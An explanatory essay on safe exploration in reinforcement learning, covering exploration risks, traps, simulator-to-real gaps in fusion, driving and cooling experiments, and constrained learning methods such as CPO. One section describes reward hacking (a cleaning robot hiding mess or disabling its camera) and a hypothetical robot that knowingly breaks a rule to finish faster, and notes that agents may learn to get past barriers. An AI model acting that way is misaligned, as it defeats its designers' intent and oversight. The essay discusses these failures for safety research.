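# Safe exploration when a learning agent's trial actions have real-world consequences

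## What exploration is and why a real mistake differs from a simulated one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher in future. Sometimes it has to try an action that does not look best on present knowledge, to find out what that action does. Researchers call this exploration. Safe exploration is learning by trial without taking actions whose harm is unacceptable, both during learning and afterwards. Most of the difficulty is in avoiding such harm during learning. Many methods can train a robot to walk well, but the robot has to fall while learning and could injure someone when it does.

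### The learning loop

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning its representation of the current situation. A rule, the policy, picks an action for that state. The environment responds, the agent updates its state, and a reward function turns what happened into a number. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

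V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ the first action, R the reward, and E the average over random outcomes. The agent does not know in advance how the environment will respond, so it cannot calculate this sum and has to estimate it from the results of actions it has tried.

The obvious policy is to take whichever action has the highest estimate so far. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, compares this greedy policy to always driving to the supermarket by the same route. A driver who tried the ring road once, during roadworks, and has used the high street ever since will never find out that the ring road is normally ten minutes faster, because the low estimate prevents the new trial that could correct it. (Overestimates correct themselves, since a driver who overrates a road takes it and finds out.) So a learner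 that never explores can stay with a poor policy however long it runs.

A simple remedy is the ε-greedy policy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks an action at random. At every step, each action has a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions, so the agent keeps testing all of them. Murphy points out that exploring this way forever is wasteful, and that designers can reduce ε towards zero over time.

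Other methods explore on purpose, following a principle that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls "optimism in the face of uncertainty". One of them, R-max, adds a bonus to every action whose results the agent does not yet know well. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains that this bonus equals the largest reward available anywhere in the problem. The agent therefore plans as if each unfamiliar action led to the best possible outcome, tries it, and either finds something good or rules it out.

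Danger appears nowhere in either recipe. The random draw ignores it, and the bonus depends only on how little the agent knows.

### A robot beside a staircase

Take a robot that moves along a landing with an open staircase on its left. It has four actions: forward, back, right and left. Left takes it over the edge. The robot has already learned that forward is best, so it never goes left by choice, but its designers have set ε to 10%. At each step it draws at random with probability 0.1, and one draw in four is the fall, which makes the risk 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5% a step. The chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. The chance of a fall within 100 steps is therefore about 92%, and the average robot lasts 40 steps. (Under the convention in *Learning to Play*, the random draw covers only the other three actions, which puts the risk at 3.3% a step and about 97% over 100 steps.)

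Lowering ε postpones the fall. At 1%, the robot has a 22% chance of falling within 100 steps and a 92% chance within 1,000. If the designers instead set ε to 1/t at step t, the risks at each step still add up without limit, and the robot eventually falls with probability 1. If they shrink ε faster, as 1/t², the robot has a 64% chance of never falling, but it makes fewer than two random moves in total, on average. It is safer because it has nearly stopped exploring, so it will probably never correct any misjudgments it still has by then.

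An optimistic robot, which uses R-max, falls sooner than an ε-greedy one. Once it has learned what forward, back and right do, left is the only action that still carries a bonus, so R-max selects it rather than leaving it to chance. In a simulator, R-max is the better method because the robot stops falling once it has learned what left does, while the ε-greedy robot keeps going over the edge once every 40 steps on average for as long as ε stays at 10%. On real stairs this advantage doesn't matter, because both methods need at least one fall and the first fall destroys the robot.

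O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control* describes the textbook version of this problem. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each ordinary move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. One fall is therefore exactly as bad as 100 moves, and the agent can try again using what it has learned. A designer can also put a −100 penalty in a real robot's reward function for falling down stairs, but the fall may break the robot before it can learn from the penalty.

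Learning to walk can take a robot thousands of falls. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that a simulated walking robot fell about 9,600 times in training, even with a recovery controller, a backup program that steps in to prevent falls, that had a catch rate of 97%. The paper leaves the move to hardware for future work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, and that a medical system cannot try dangerous treatments at random.

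### What makes a simulated trial harmless

The most obvious difference is that an experimenter can return a simulator to its starting state without effort, as often as they like. With a real robot, a person usually has to walk over and pick it up. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes this labour in its mathematical model by giving the agent an extra action that calls for human help when it has reached a state it cannot leave. This works only where a person can put things back as they were.

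A simulator also lets an experimenter run thousands of copies of an agent at once and pool their experience, so losing any one copy doesn't matter. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes which policy is best, using the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route needs only 10 steps, but it cuts through a crowd, and on any given trip the robot has a 1% risk of being wrecked there. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80.

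If replacements are free, the direct route is the right choice. But a single robot that takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. On average, it makes 99 deliveries in its life and earns about 8,900 points. The slow robot passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. The standard objective, the expected sum of rewards, averages over many possible runs, although a machine in the world gets only one.

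Simulations also have no bystanders to harm. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, observes that simulated robots typically operate in a closed world of walls and task objects, where they can't damage themselves or anything else of value. The consequences of a simulated mistake disappear when the experimenter ends the run, whereas a burn or a deleted file outlasts the training session.

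A simulated mistake harms no one, but an agent that trains in a world without people also has no chance to learn to avoid them. For this reason, Lehman suggests adding things worth protecting to simulated worlds. The designer has to think of these things, though, and the simulated versions have to respond as the real ones would. Any difference in how they respond is part of what researchers call the sim-to-real gap.

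### Traps

*AIXIjs* (2017) defines a trap as a state with no way out and very low reward. A wider definition is better here, in which a trap is a state or set of states from which the agent or the people around it cannot recover. A robot that injures someone and drives on is not trapped as measured by its own reward, but the injured person may never recover.

Traps can be hard to learn about. *TW-CRL* (2025) notes that they often carry no penalty, so an agent can enter one without any drop in its score and discover only later, if at all, that it can no longer reach its goal. An agent can also enter a trap gradually. In a coin game that Baumann and colleagues analyse, a player who stakes everything each round gains 50% on heads and loses 40% on tails. The average wealth over all players grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together leave a player with 90% of the starting sum, so almost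 every player's wealth shrinks towards zero. Baumann and colleagues also report that agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, lost money at this game.

In an ergodic world, one without traps, the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. It can eventually undo any mistake, so exploring by visiting the least familiar states is a sound plan. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in practical problems. Their own robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover after a crash.

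Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain why assuming that every mistake is recoverable is worse than most simplifications. An algorithm that wrongly assumes noise has a bell-shaped distribution usually does only slightly worse, but one that wrongly assumes every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most known methods with theoretical performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable. The second assumption is reasonable in a simulator, but neither is safe to make about real machinery without checking.

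People manage to explore despite traps. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a model helicopter who spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, sets it down, and repeats this a few times, always staying low enough that cutting the power would still land it safely. They formalize this idea by calling an exploration policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get back to its starting state with probability at least δ.

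The definition requires the agent to know enough to get back, which is stricter than requiring that a return route exist. In one example, an agent considering a move to a new place believes two maps are equally likely. The way back is by the upper road on one map and by the lower road on the other. A return route certainly exists, but the move is unsafe because the agent doesn't know which road it is. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can calculate, and gives up some exploration as a result.

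### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. It describes the problem as how to ensure that exploratory actions do not have bad or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. This allows some harm in exchange for knowledge but leaves open who decides whether the harm is worth it, which matters a good deal when one party gains the knowledge and another is harmed.

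"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper suggests that even an agent that knows little should often be able to avoid such dangers. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. ε-greedy and R-max don't use such knowledge. More sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do even more harm, because a coherent bad plan may get further toward a harmful outcome than random actions would.

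"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that engineers can often avoid the problem in practice by hard-coding a safeguard. For example, when a robot helicopter that is learning to fly gets too close to the ground, a fixed routine can override the learned policy and spin the propellers to gain height. (This is a simple relative of what is now called a shield, a separate component that removes or replaces unsafe actions before the machine carries them out.) The override works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in far more ways than anyone could list. Even careful designers can write rules only for the failures they have thought of, and exploration takes the agent into situations that nobody has examined.

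Amodei and colleagues then outline six approaches to the problem. The first is to have the agent maximise a risk-sensitive criterion, which may focus on the worst case, keep the probability of a very bad result small, or penalise variation in results. With such a criterion, the delivery robot would take the slow route, but it would still need to know before the first disaster that the crowd is dangerous.

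The second route is to learn from demonstrations. If there are recordings of experts behaving near-optimally, the agent can copy them and then explore only slightly beyond what they did, which may remove most of the need for trial and error. The third route is to explore in simulation and then act conservatively in the real world. Amodei and colleagues thought some real exploration would probably always be necessary, since a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations.

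Bounded exploration, the fourth route, lets the agent act freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another program has time to rescue it. One variant measures safety and performance separately, and improves performance while constraining safety. Later constrained learners work similarly, capping the average measured harm per episode. The fifth route relies on a trusted policy and a model of the environment. The agent may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy could still pull out of the dive.

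The last approach is for the agent to ask a human before taking any action that might be unsafe. However, the agent may explore too often for people to keep up, or too fast for them to judge its actions. It also has to recognise which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, which is easy for a cleaning robot but hard for an aircraft.

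Amodei and colleagues' list is dated as a guide to methods, since nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive criteria with deep neural networks when they wrote it. But their statement of the problem still holds. Ten years later, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* still describes designing exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together as an open problem.

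All six routes get knowledge of danger from a source other than the dangerous trial, such as an expert, a model, a simulator's author or a supervisor. Even the risk-sensitive agent needs an estimate of the risk. Lehman argues that this is unavoidable. He says an agent seems to need one of three things to learn what is unsafe: an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of everything that can go wrong, or live experience under an overseer who blocks unsafe actions. Each of these requires extensive expertise or direct human intervention, so he concludes that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight. The argument is informal, but the staircase example supports it, because the robot cannot learn what moving left will do by moving forward, back and right.

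### Three kinds of harm

A learning agent can do harm for reasons unrelated to exploration, and people often confuse such harm with harm caused by exploration. The cleaning robot can illustrate three of these reasons.

In the first case, the robot puts the wet mop in the outlet because it has never encountered an outlet and does not know what will happen. Its reward function may be perfectly good. In Lehman's version, the designers have correctly set a penalty for breaking a vase, but the robot still has to break one to experience the penalty. Of the three cases, this is the only one that counts as a failure of safe exploration in the original sense, because the harm comes from not knowing what an action does.

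In the second, the designers reward the robot for an environment free of visible mess, and it covers the mess or disables its own camera. The robot is successfully maximising its reward, but the reward is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it occurs even in very simple systems. Lehman recounts an early experiment in which Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and rewarded them for moving forward. They evolved tall, rigid bodies that scored by falling over. Such a learner does what its designers specified, and Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, stress that it does not "know" it is breaking any rules.

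In the third case, the robot has been told to stay out of the server room. It can state this instruction, recognises that it applies to the door in front of it, and correctly predicts what will happen if it goes in. It goes in anyway because that is the quickest way to finish the job. Saying that the robot "knows" the action is forbidden means only that it can state and apply the instruction, and implies nothing about inner experience. The 2016 list of five problems has no separate entry for this case, and the cleaning robot in its examples has no written rules to break.

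A good test from Amodei and colleagues for telling the first case from the second is to imagine that the agent knows exactly what its actions do. The robot with the mop would then keep it out of the outlet. The robot with the wrong reward would still hide the mess, probably more skillfully, so someone would have to change the reward. The robot at the server-room door would just make a better plan.

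The boundaries between these failures are not perfectly sharp. The second can lead to the third, because training that rewards results an agent got by breaking a rule tends to produce an agent that breaks rules. The distinction still matters when choosing a safeguard. A barrier at the top of the stairs protects a robot that might blunder over the edge, because the robot's random moves don't depend on where the barrier is. Once an agent can find out where the barrier ends and has some reason to be on the other side, its moves can depend on the barrier's position, and the barrier may no longer protect it.

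## Learning in a simulator or on the real machine

The simplest way to keep trial and error from hurting anyone is to do it in a simulator. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue that an agent that learns entirely in a simulator cannot cause a real failure while it learns, so it does not need safe exploration. They add that perfect simulators are rare in robotics and driving. Three experiments published between 2018 and 2022 make a useful test because one team had a good simulator, one had a crude one, and one had none.

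### A fusion controller that practised only in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, with the aim of producing fusion power. Physicists often want a vertically stretched plasma because it holds heat better, but it is unstable and can hit the wall within milliseconds if the fields are wrong. The sudden loss of the plasma, called a disruption, can damage the machine.

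Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, 10,000 times a second. All the training took place in a simulator, with 5,000 copies running in parallel, and usually took one to three days. The network explored by randomly varying its voltage commands. Before the real experiments, the team removed this variation and fixed the network's weights, so it neither explored nor learned on TCV.

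The policy therefore needed no real trials, but the team did need data from real experiments on TCV to build the simulator. They used it to set the sensor delays, the noise and the plausible ranges of the plasma's properties, and they started each simulated run from a state reconstructed from an earlier experiment.

Degrave and colleagues also ended any simulated run that entered a region where they knew the simulator was unreliable, and gave the policy a large negative reward, so it learned to avoid those regions. They enforced operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, in the same way. TCV's power supplies could stick at zero output when the current in a coil changed direction. To prevent this, they used a reward that discouraged currents near zero. The policy learned to cross zero with a higher voltage, and the power supplies stopped sticking.

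In each real experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset moment. In a basic test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in plasma current and 0.75 cm in plasma shape, within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. In a later test, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Some quantities settled slightly off target.

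The main risk was a disruption. Degrave and colleagues say their policies are not guaranteed to avoid one. They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic cut-out for any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions. The laboratory that owned the machine therefore faced the risk during deployment instead of training.

### A car that learned on the road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a network in a real car, a two-seater electric Renault Twizy weighing 500 kg, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The network started with random weights and received images from one camera, plus the car's speed and steering angle. Its reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over.

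The driver could take control with the wheel, the pedals or an emergency stop, which ended the trial, and then put the car back in the middle of the lane. A trial also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. At that speed it covers less than three metres a second, so a person has time to react. The team also set the exploration noise with the driver in mind, because small deviations that die away quickly are easier to anticipate, although the network learns more from larger ones.

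The car learned to follow the lane from raw images in 35 trials and 37 minutes, and then needed one takeover in a test on the full road. A version that first compressed the images learned in only 11 trials and 15 minutes, and needed no takeovers in its test. A car that drove straight needed 11 takeovers, and one that steered at random needed 34. The raw-image version covered 299 metres in training, an average of less than nine metres per trial.

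Kendall and colleagues built a simple driving game as a simulator and used it to choose settings such as the learning rate and the rule for ending a trial, which presumably spared the driver many failed sessions. Compressing the images helped little in the simulator, but it cut the number of trials by two thirds on the real road, where the scenery was more complicated. A team that relied on the simulator alone might well have dropped compression.

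The obvious danger was a collision, and the safety driver was most exposed to it. Other motorists sometimes wanted to use the road during the experiments, and the team could then cancel the trial with an "undo" command, which restored the network to its state before the trial. This was useful for learning, but the command could not have reversed any physical damage from a collision.

The set-up also gets harder to use as the car improves. The driver takes over less often, so the network has less to learn from. If the car became good enough to test at 80 km/h, the driver would have far less time to intervene.

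### Cooling buildings without a simulator

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a program trained on working buildings because the researchers had no accurate simulator of the equipment. One site was a university campus, and the other contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER chose settings for the plant that chills the cooling water, and it was rewarded for the energy it saved.

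BCOOLER chose its settings by elimination. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that satisfied 59 fixed rules about the equipment. Ten neural networks then predicted what each combination would do to energy use and to 24 measured quantities, such as water temperature, that had to stay within limits. The program discarded a combination unless

average prediction + spread between the networks ≤ limit

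so the more the networks disagreed, the further a setting had to stay from the limit. (For a lower limit the signs reverse.) In 95% of decisions BCOOLER then took the best remaining option and counted disagreement about energy use against it. In the other 5% it explored, counting the same disagreement in an option's favour. This is a great deal more careful than the ε-greedy robot by the staircase.

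The old rule-based controller remained available as a backup throughout. It took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permissible setting, and staff could also switch BCOOLER off whenever they disliked its choices. In either case, a person had to switch BCOOLER back on.

Records of cautious behaviour contain little information about what else would have been safe. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old controller, but live exploration was still necessary because that controller nearly always did the same thing in the same conditions. Networks trained on its records predicted energy use quite well while ignoring the settings, so they were useless for choosing settings. The team ended up training only on data that BCOOLER had produced, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

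The team retrained the networks every day on the latest data. During a three-month test at each site, BCOOLER and the old controller ran on alternate days, which works out to roughly 13,000 BCOOLER decisions per site, about 650 of them exploratory. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the old controller at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. It kept the 24 measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Some violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet. The building managers had never had to write such rules down before, so the team loosened the limits as it went along.

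BCOOLER's mistakes would have affected tenants, students and patients, who were not running the experiment. The best defence of the experiment is that the likely harm was a room a few degrees too warm, which the old controller could soon correct. The chillers needed more protection because switching them on and off too often wears them out. A handwritten rule therefore decided how many to run, and the agent never explored that choice.

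### How optimisation finds a simulator's errors

No simulator responds to every action exactly as the world does. This sim-to-real gap matters more for a learning agent than for, say, an engineer checking a finished design, because training pushes the agent to exploit simulator errors that raise its score.

Suppose a delivery robot must round a corner with a radius of half a metre as fast as it can. It skids if its speed exceeds √(μgr), where μ is the grip of the floor, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the radius. The simulator models a dry floor with μ = 0.8, so the simulated robot skids above 2.0 metres per second. The real floor is polished, with μ = 0.5, so the real robot skids above 1.6 metres per second.

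Early in training, the robot corners at 1 metre per second. The simulator already models the floor incorrectly, but the error has no effect because at that speed the robot would get round both the simulated corner and the real one. Training then rewards each increase in speed. Above 1.6 metres per second, going faster helps only in the simulator, but the reward doesn't reflect the difference. Training ends with a policy that corners at just under 2.0 metres per second, and the robot skids at the first real corner.

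If the simulated floor had been too slippery instead, the robot would have learned to corner safely but too slowly. Optimisation selects dangerous policies when simulator errors make them look good, while errors in the other direction only reduce performance somewhat.

The same thing happens when a simulator is right on average. If 1,000 policies are equally good in reality and each gets a simulated score with an independent random error, the highest score will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations too high. With only ten policies, it will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. A more thorough search in the same simulator therefore makes the winning policy's score less trustworthy. Degrave and colleagues give a related warning that more powerful networks with memory might overfit to the simulator and then fail on the real tokamak.

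Degrave and colleagues kept the policy out of regions where the simulator was known to be inaccurate, which deals with errors that people have already noticed. To deal with other errors, engineers vary the simulator.

### Randomised simulators and pessimism

In domain randomisation, the designer trains one policy across many versions of the simulator. Degrave and colleagues drew new values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile at the start of each run and hid them from the policy, so it had to learn behaviour that worked for all of them. The method assumes that the real machine resembles some version in the range used in training. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), which applied a similar method to a different tokamak, reports that the controller still works outside the conditions covered in training, but less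 precisely.

Even when the range includes the real machine, randomisation may not make the policy safe. For example, a policy might be trained on ten simulated floors, each more slippery than the last, with a cost limit (the average measured harm allowed per episode) of one skid in ten corners. The policy can meet this limit by skidding at every corner on the most slippery floor and never on the other nine. If the real floor is like the most slippery one, the robot will skid at every corner.

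As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, put a bound on how much worse the real machine can be. In simplified form,

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × model error

Here the model error is the average distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality. L measures how steeply future costs can rise as the state changes, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. If γ is 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a small error at each step can become a large error in total cost.

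Measuring the model error requires the real machine, so SPiDR uses a substitute that it can calculate in simulation, the variance v of the next states that several randomised simulators produce from the same action. It then trains the policy on a penalised cost, c + λv, where c is the ordinary cost and λ sets the degree of pessimism. At 1 metre per second, the delivery robot would follow the same path on all ten floors, so there would be no penalty. At higher speeds, it would skid on some floors and not on others, v would rise, and the policy would learn to slow down before reaching those speeds.

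As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, entirely in simulation and then ran them on the real machines. Ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR, their more cautious method, stayed within it on both. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed all its trials without falling, whereas with RAMU, a competing method run with its default settings, it fell in about 88% of them. SPiDR's caution reduced performance little, and on the race car SPiDR scored higher because the less cautious policies often overshot the target.

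These results are good, but they come from few trials, five for each car policy and ten for each Go1 policy. A robot that falls on average once in twenty runs would have a 60% chance of completing ten without a fall.

SPiDR also has a proof that the real machine will keep within the cost limit. The proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the true effect of the model error, which requires a suitable λ and a real machine that is not too different from the simulated ones. It also requires that some policy can keep within the limit once the penalty is added. According to As and colleagues, if no policy can, the designer has to improve the simulator or have the agent learn safely on the real machine.

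The assumption about distance from the real machine is the weakest. Judging from the method's logic, I think it is the most likely to fail unnoticed.

The simulators' predictions can differ only because of things that vary between the simulators. If none of them includes a wet patch or a person stepping out of a doorway, they all predict the same wrong next state and the penalty is zero. As and colleagues trained a race-car policy in a simulator that lacked some of the physics of the one they tested it in, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit. This is encouraging, but leaving out some tyre physics is a much smaller omission than leaving out a pedestrian.

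### Fusion control since 2022

Training in simulation has since become established in fusion research. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) lists four more tokamaks on which researchers have demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning: DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a simulator reconstructed from recorded experiments, and a controller that then held the plasma steady in multiple real experiments. Work on cooling has advanced less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence from Luo and colleagues as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout.

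The gap between simulation and the real machine remains. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports a controller that followed its targets on the real machine but with persistent errors, probably because the plasma rotation measurements came from one source in simulation and another in the experiment.

Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, wanted to shut down a high-performance plasma quickly without a disruption. Physics-based simulators handle this phase badly, so the team trained a simulator on records of 311 earlier shutdowns, used reinforcement learning to plan a safe sequence of settings, and programmed the plan into TCV. Over nine real experiments, they retrained the simulator several times on the new results.

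In the fourth experiment the plasma disrupted. The team traced this to a small control error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall, which had made the plasma much more unstable than planned. The training environment had not included such errors, so Wang and colleagues added them. In later experiments similar errors occurred without the same sharp rise in instability. All four experiments on the final day ended successfully, including two at a plasma current about 20% higher than before, for which the team had no shutdown records.

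This is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but it took a real disruption to reveal what was missing. TCV could withstand one, but Wang and colleagues warn that the risk becomes intolerable at the high currents and energies of future machines. They also give a reason to doubt that a small step beyond a larger machine's last experiment will change its behavior only slightly. At JET, a large European tokamak, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of experiments that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

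### What a frozen policy gives up

Simulation removes the need for safe exploration only if the policy stops learning when it leaves the simulator and the simulator covers every danger that matters. The controller of Degrave and colleagues met the first condition. The disruption at TCV shows how hard it is to know whether a simulator meets the second, because the simulator left out a small, ordinary error on a machine that researchers had studied for years.

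Freezing a policy also has a price, which depends on how much the world changes. A tokamak experiment lasts a second or two, and engineers can retrain between experiments. A cooling plant runs for years. Luo and colleagues found that dirt built up in the chillers, cleaning suddenly restored their efficiency, and temperature sensors drifted until someone recalibrated them. In one case a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor that counted for the limit, and BCOOLER learned to allow for the difference. A frozen policy would have gone on using whatever was true when training ended. (Developers of coding assistants face a similar choice between simulated users and live ones, whose habits also change.)

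When a policy resumes learning on the real machine, the agent must again explore safely, though it no longer has to start from nothing. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious policy from simulation or past data as a fallback while a more ambitious one learns. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the total is below the cost limit, the agent may take the action, and otherwise the fallback acts instead.

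Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps every learning episode within the limit, and they have tested it on real hardware. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe in every version of the world consistent with the agent's prior knowledge, and that the real world is one of those versions. A simulator can supply that knowledge, but if it omits a danger, both the fallback and the cost estimate can be wrong.

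## Constrained learning and the Safety Gym experiments

SOOPER's cost limit comes from a framework known as the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of the learning loop, with its states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a second number, a cost, which the agent incurs whenever it does something its designers count as unsafe. The problem is then to

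maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode under the policy π, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the cost limit, which the designers choose.

Instead of setting a constraint, designers could subtract a fixed penalty from the agent's reward for each unsafe act. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for constrained learning, explains the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

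The penalty for unsafe behavior is hard to set by hand. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned plenty of reward but spent a great deal of time outside the safe area. With a weight of 5, it kept that time low but never learned to earn any reward.

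### Raising the fine after the harm

The standard way to adjust the fine uses a Lagrangian, which combines reward and cost in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Here λ is the fine for each unit of cost, and it cannot be negative. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, then compares the average cost of the latest episodes with the limit and moves λ in proportion to the difference:

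new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

where α is a step size. Suppose that d is 25, α is 0.02, λ starts at 0, and the agent runs a batch of 30 episodes before each update.

| Batch | Average cost per episode | Excess over the limit | λ after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 1.2 |

The fine is working, since the average cost has halved. But each rise in λ comes after the batch that caused it, so it can affect only later episodes. Over the three batches, the agent exceeds its limit by 30 × (35 + 20 + 5) = 1,800 units of cost. If a unit is one collision, that is 1,800 more collisions than the designers were willing to accept.

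This delay is built into the method because λ equals α times the total excess so far (here 0.02 × 60 = 1.2), unless λ has hit zero along the way. If the task needs a penalty of 1.2 to hold the agent at its limit, the agent must first accumulate an excess of 60, however it is spread over the batches. A step size of 0.2 would need only a tenth of that excess, but the first batch alone would then push λ to 7, and the agent might stop attempting the task.

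Achiam and colleagues also tried starting with a very high λ of 1,000 on their simplest robot. This kept costs within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. They doubt this would be enough in general, because λ falls while the agent stays within the limit, and the agent may later discover a new behavior. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training. Its costs then rose sharply, faster than λ could increase.

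### Limiting each change to the policy

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy near the limit, including the ones in the middle of training. After each batch, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that meets two conditions:

predicted J_c(new policy) ≤ d

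average KL divergence between new and old policy ≤ δ

KL divergence measures how differently the two policies would act, so δ caps the size of each step. The cap is needed because the predictions come from episodes run under the old policy and get less reliable as the new policy moves away from it.

CPO also recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so it doesn't have to wait for excess cost to build up. If the agent is over the limit and no permitted change would bring it back under, CPO ignores reward and takes a step only to lower cost. In the example above, a CPO learner would still have incurred the first batch's excess cost, but it would probably have spent the next few updates only reducing cost.

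Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact CPO step cannot go over the limit by more than a certain amount:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

In this bound, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state. The guarantee can be very weak. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed d by up to 140. But if each step's cost is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound excludes no possible cost.

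A stricter version of the update provably stays within the limit if training starts within it, but its steps would be too small to be useful. The practical algorithm approximates the weaker version from a sample of episodes. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin. A learned model estimated the chance of soon entering an unsafe state, and CPO counted that estimate as extra cost.

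"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the constraint cost close to the limit in every case. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit too, but it often overshot or over-corrected during training.

### The Safety Gym experiments

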